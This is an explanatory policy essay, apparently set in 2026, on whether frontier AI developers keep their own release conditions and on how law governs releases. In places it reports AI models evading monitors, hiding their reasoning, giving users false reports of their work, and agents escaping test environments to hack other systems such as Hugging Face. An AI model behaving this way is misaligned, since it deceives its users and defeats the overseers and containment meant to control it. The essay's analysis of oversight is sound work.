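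OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2's release, sets out different controls for each stage of a model's development and deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. It tests their alignment before its own staff use them, and monitors them closely during internal deployment. Before releasing them to the public, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at that larger scale.

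Anthropic's delay to pre-training applies the safety condition even earlier, before there is a model to test. This is reasonable for security, because thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A company that starts improving its security after training has begun may finish too late. The delay is harder to justify for alignment, since researchers usually learn how a model misbehaves by training and studying it. Six weeks of preparation can give them better methods and monitoring, but they will still have to test the model once it exists.

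Developers also give up more when gates come earlier. When a company delays a release, its researchers can often keep using the model, including to build the next one. When it restricts internal use, it loses some of that help. The company therefore has a stronger reason to keep such restrictions short, but they are also better evidence that it is taking a danger seriously, provided that outsiders can tell what it has restricted.

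Outsiders can see whether a model has gone on sale, but they usually can't tell whether a training run would have started in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one generation of models and would now spend the time and computing power on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would probably expose it. The METR employees who now work at Anthropic's offices may be able to find out what its computers were doing in December, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

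## Can developers be relied on to keep their own release conditions?

Anthropic decided to delay its next pre-training run and will also decide when the delay ends. Most developers in the industry likewise set their own release conditions and decide when they have met them. The argument against relying on these conditions is that the developer decides how safe is safe enough, runs most of the tests, loses money while it holds a model back, and can rewrite the conditions. A company in that position will probably relax its conditions when they become expensive.

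The first two premises are largely true, although outsiders now run some of the tests. The third depends on the company's incentives. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $300 million, and releasing now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society is better off if the company waits. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $100 million, so it is better off launching. A company may still wait because its staff care about safety or because it fears regulation, so companies' past conduct is better evidence than this calculation.

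### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then adjust its own safeguards in that area only if:

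- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a LinkedIn message reported by Fortune that the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

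The clause is sensible in that a strict filter on ChatGPT inconveniences biologists and stops few attackers if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the third condition is weak because it compares OpenAI with the careless rival. If the rival blocks half of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

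OpenAI hasn't announced any use of the clause. It justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by saying the safeguards met its own standard, and didn't cite a competitor.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this didn't prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic therefore couldn't make a strong public case that other companies should act too.
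- **Politics.** The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
- **Cost.** Some of the protections for later models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Competition made release conditions harder to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, Anthropic's old rule also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

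The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next major version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily come to see the pledge as a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

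GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. That's a fair defence of the new document, but it also supports much of the sceptic's case. Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before competition had really tested it. Its current policy still says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

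Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their protections or delay until it does. If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Under these promises, Anthropic doesn't have to sacrifice itself for no benefit. But they don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

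Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision allowed the trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Another narrowed guaranteed access to the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The fourth premise is therefore true, though Anthropic publishes a log of its changes.

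In November, nine months after dropping its written pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed both training and releases, although no public rule clearly required it to. Such a pledge therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a company will pause.

### Releases that tested OpenAI's rules

A developer can also avoid a condition by deciding that it doesn't apply. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and the company's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. GPT-4.1 was probably not dangerous, since OpenAI judged at the time that none of its models could pose severe risks in areas such as biology. But customers had to accept the company's classification without seeing the evidence for it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told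 Fortune that other developers had also published safety reports late or not at all.

Astra is a harder case. OpenAI said on release day that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that part of Astra used a design called recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as text and reads them back. A looped model can pass its internal numbers through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. The design is attractive because studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*.

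Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed readable. But he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

OpenAI could reasonably defend the release. Astra did better than its predecessor on most alignment tests, it evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and OpenAI had added monitoring to its public products. But the framework sets no minimum for how readable a model's reasoning must be. If OpenAI discovers that a model has some ability to undermine the safeguards, the framework requires only that the argument for those safeguards still hold, and OpenAI decides whether it does. Astra could therefore become harder to monitor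 without clearly failing any condition.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra as a Critical model is harder to reconcile with its rules. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. When OpenAI found in August that Astra might be Critical, it paused only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had promised to update the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI then released Astra, apparently without finishing that update.

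The requirements OpenAI introduced in August were substantial, and the company did delay the model. OpenAI can argue that these requirements were the missing standard, but it wrote them after discovering that it had a Critical model, when it knew how burdensome each one would be. Writing rules in advance is supposed to prevent a developer from setting requirements with that knowledge.

### Evidence in the developers' favour

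The same companies have also accepted commercial setbacks. OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training in 2026. Both have published findings that made their products look worse, including OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to publish them.

Developers have also copied one another's safety practices. Anthropic's first policy led others to publish their own. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform which dangers OpenAI tracks. Some companies built similar classifiers against biological weapons.

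Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. This is only his account, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

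When one company drops a safety commitment, others can also follow. GovAI worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to justify weakening their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who exposed the Bing test in India, made a similar point about Astra's design, saying that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

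The record supports limited trust in developers. They have accepted delays of weeks or months, usually after an alarming incident or test result. No leading developer has publicly faced a condition that it couldn't meet for a year while a rival sold an equivalent model. The sceptic's argument is about that situation, so the delays of 2026 don't refute it.

### When anyone can download a similar model

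Published weights weaken the case for delaying a hosted model's release, because its safeguards can't stop someone who runs an equally capable model on their own hardware. In late 2026, the best models with published weights come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best hosted ones.

Suppose a developer delays the release of a hosted model by one month to add safeguards against a new kind of cyberattack. The safeguards prevent most attackers from using this kind of attack until an equally capable downloadable model appears. If that happens six months after the hosted model was ready, defenders have six months to repair their software, but if it happens after one month, the same delay gives them only one month.

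The overall gap is a rough guide at best, because a model can be six months behind in general but only two months behind at finding software flaws, or the reverse. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so some attackers will keep using hosted services.

A developer can abuse the comparison with existing models too. If each new release adds 10% to the existing risk, each one looks acceptable by itself, but ten in a row multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. OpenAI avoids this in its biology threshold by comparing models with the tools of 2021, but its clause about rivals has no such fixed baseline.

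However small the gap becomes, safeguards against misalignment keep their value, and the case for holding back a model that misbehaves on its own is just as strong. If GPT-6.1 Astra gave its users false reports about what it had done, a free Chinese model wouldn't have made those reports less harmful.

### What the law requires before release

Legislators have turned parts of the voluntary policies into law, but mostly the parts about disclosure.

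The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer proposes its own criteria for "acceptable", so it still partly sets its own release conditions. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines.

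California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can change the framework, but must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. Developers can therefore be punished for breaking their frameworks, and the public can see when they make important changes. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not break the law.

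New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026.

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before a release. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that gave the government a somewhat larger role, but it doesn't require the tests Amodei wants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the White House said at the time that companies needed no permission to launch.

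*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making them binding.

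| Authority | Main duties around release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the model, reduce serious risks and, under the code, report to the AI Office | The Commission can restrict sales in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model | None under SB 53; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
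| New York, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | None under the RAISE Act; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | No statutory approval; voluntary testing and the White House accord | No general power over releases, but a directive took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 |

California's maximum fine is small compared with the $300 million that a month's delay costs the company in the earlier example. The law works mainly through publicity and the risk of lawsuits.

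A developer's chief executive can stop a model, and so can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The European Commission can stop one in the EU market. The US government has also forced a model offline, but it did so without a published safety standard for releases, so developers can't know in advance what would lead to another order.

### Should a government control releases?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a formal system in which qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need safety approval before they can carry passengers. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be a public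 agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. To prevent abuse, he wanted the law to limit the government's power to those four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

In November, Dario Amodei also proposed limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

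One objection is that strict rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The worry is reasonable, because safety testing has large fixed costs. A $20 million testing programme would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Legislators have tried to spare smaller developers with thresholds such as California's $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether these free them from the burden.

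Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he distrusts Anthropic as an advocate for this view, pointing out that it is winning the race it wants to slow, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His argument supports a truly independent public authority more than it supports leaving things as they are.

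Others object that the tests aren't good enough to justify a legal ban. Anthropic wrote in February that the science of evaluation couldn't give definitive answers about some thresholds, yet four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed blocking releases based on such evaluations. A regulator could easily stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But developers already make the same decision from the same uncertain evidence, and a regulator, even without better tests, wouldn't lose sales while a model waits. A regulator would also face political pressure and know less about the model, so the limits Amodei proposes on its power are as important as the power to block releases.

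In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting more effort into society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that quickly repairs its software and keeps good backups is safer whether an attacker uses a hosted, stolen or downloaded model. This is a strong argument in a world with capable open models, but resilience takes years to build and helps more with some dangers than others. Repairing software is much easier than protecting a population from a new disease. Delaying a model's release can also give people time to prepare, so release conditions and resilience work well together.

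### Models that may never be fit for release

Some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that any release condition will be enough. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, because researchers didn't know how to control them and the models had become better at hiding their reasoning. Some thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

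This view comes from anonymous sources rather than a survey, so nobody can tell how common it is. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even when doing so was costly.

One option under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only some of what the models produce. This would prevent customers from misusing the models directly, but it would give a few companies sole use of the most powerful AI. The models could still escape the companies' control, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

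It would also keep the models outside many of the new laws, which mostly apply when a developer puts a model on the market. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the state can't order them to stop using one. The European Union's power over internal use is unsettled. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because of the AI Act's exemption for research.
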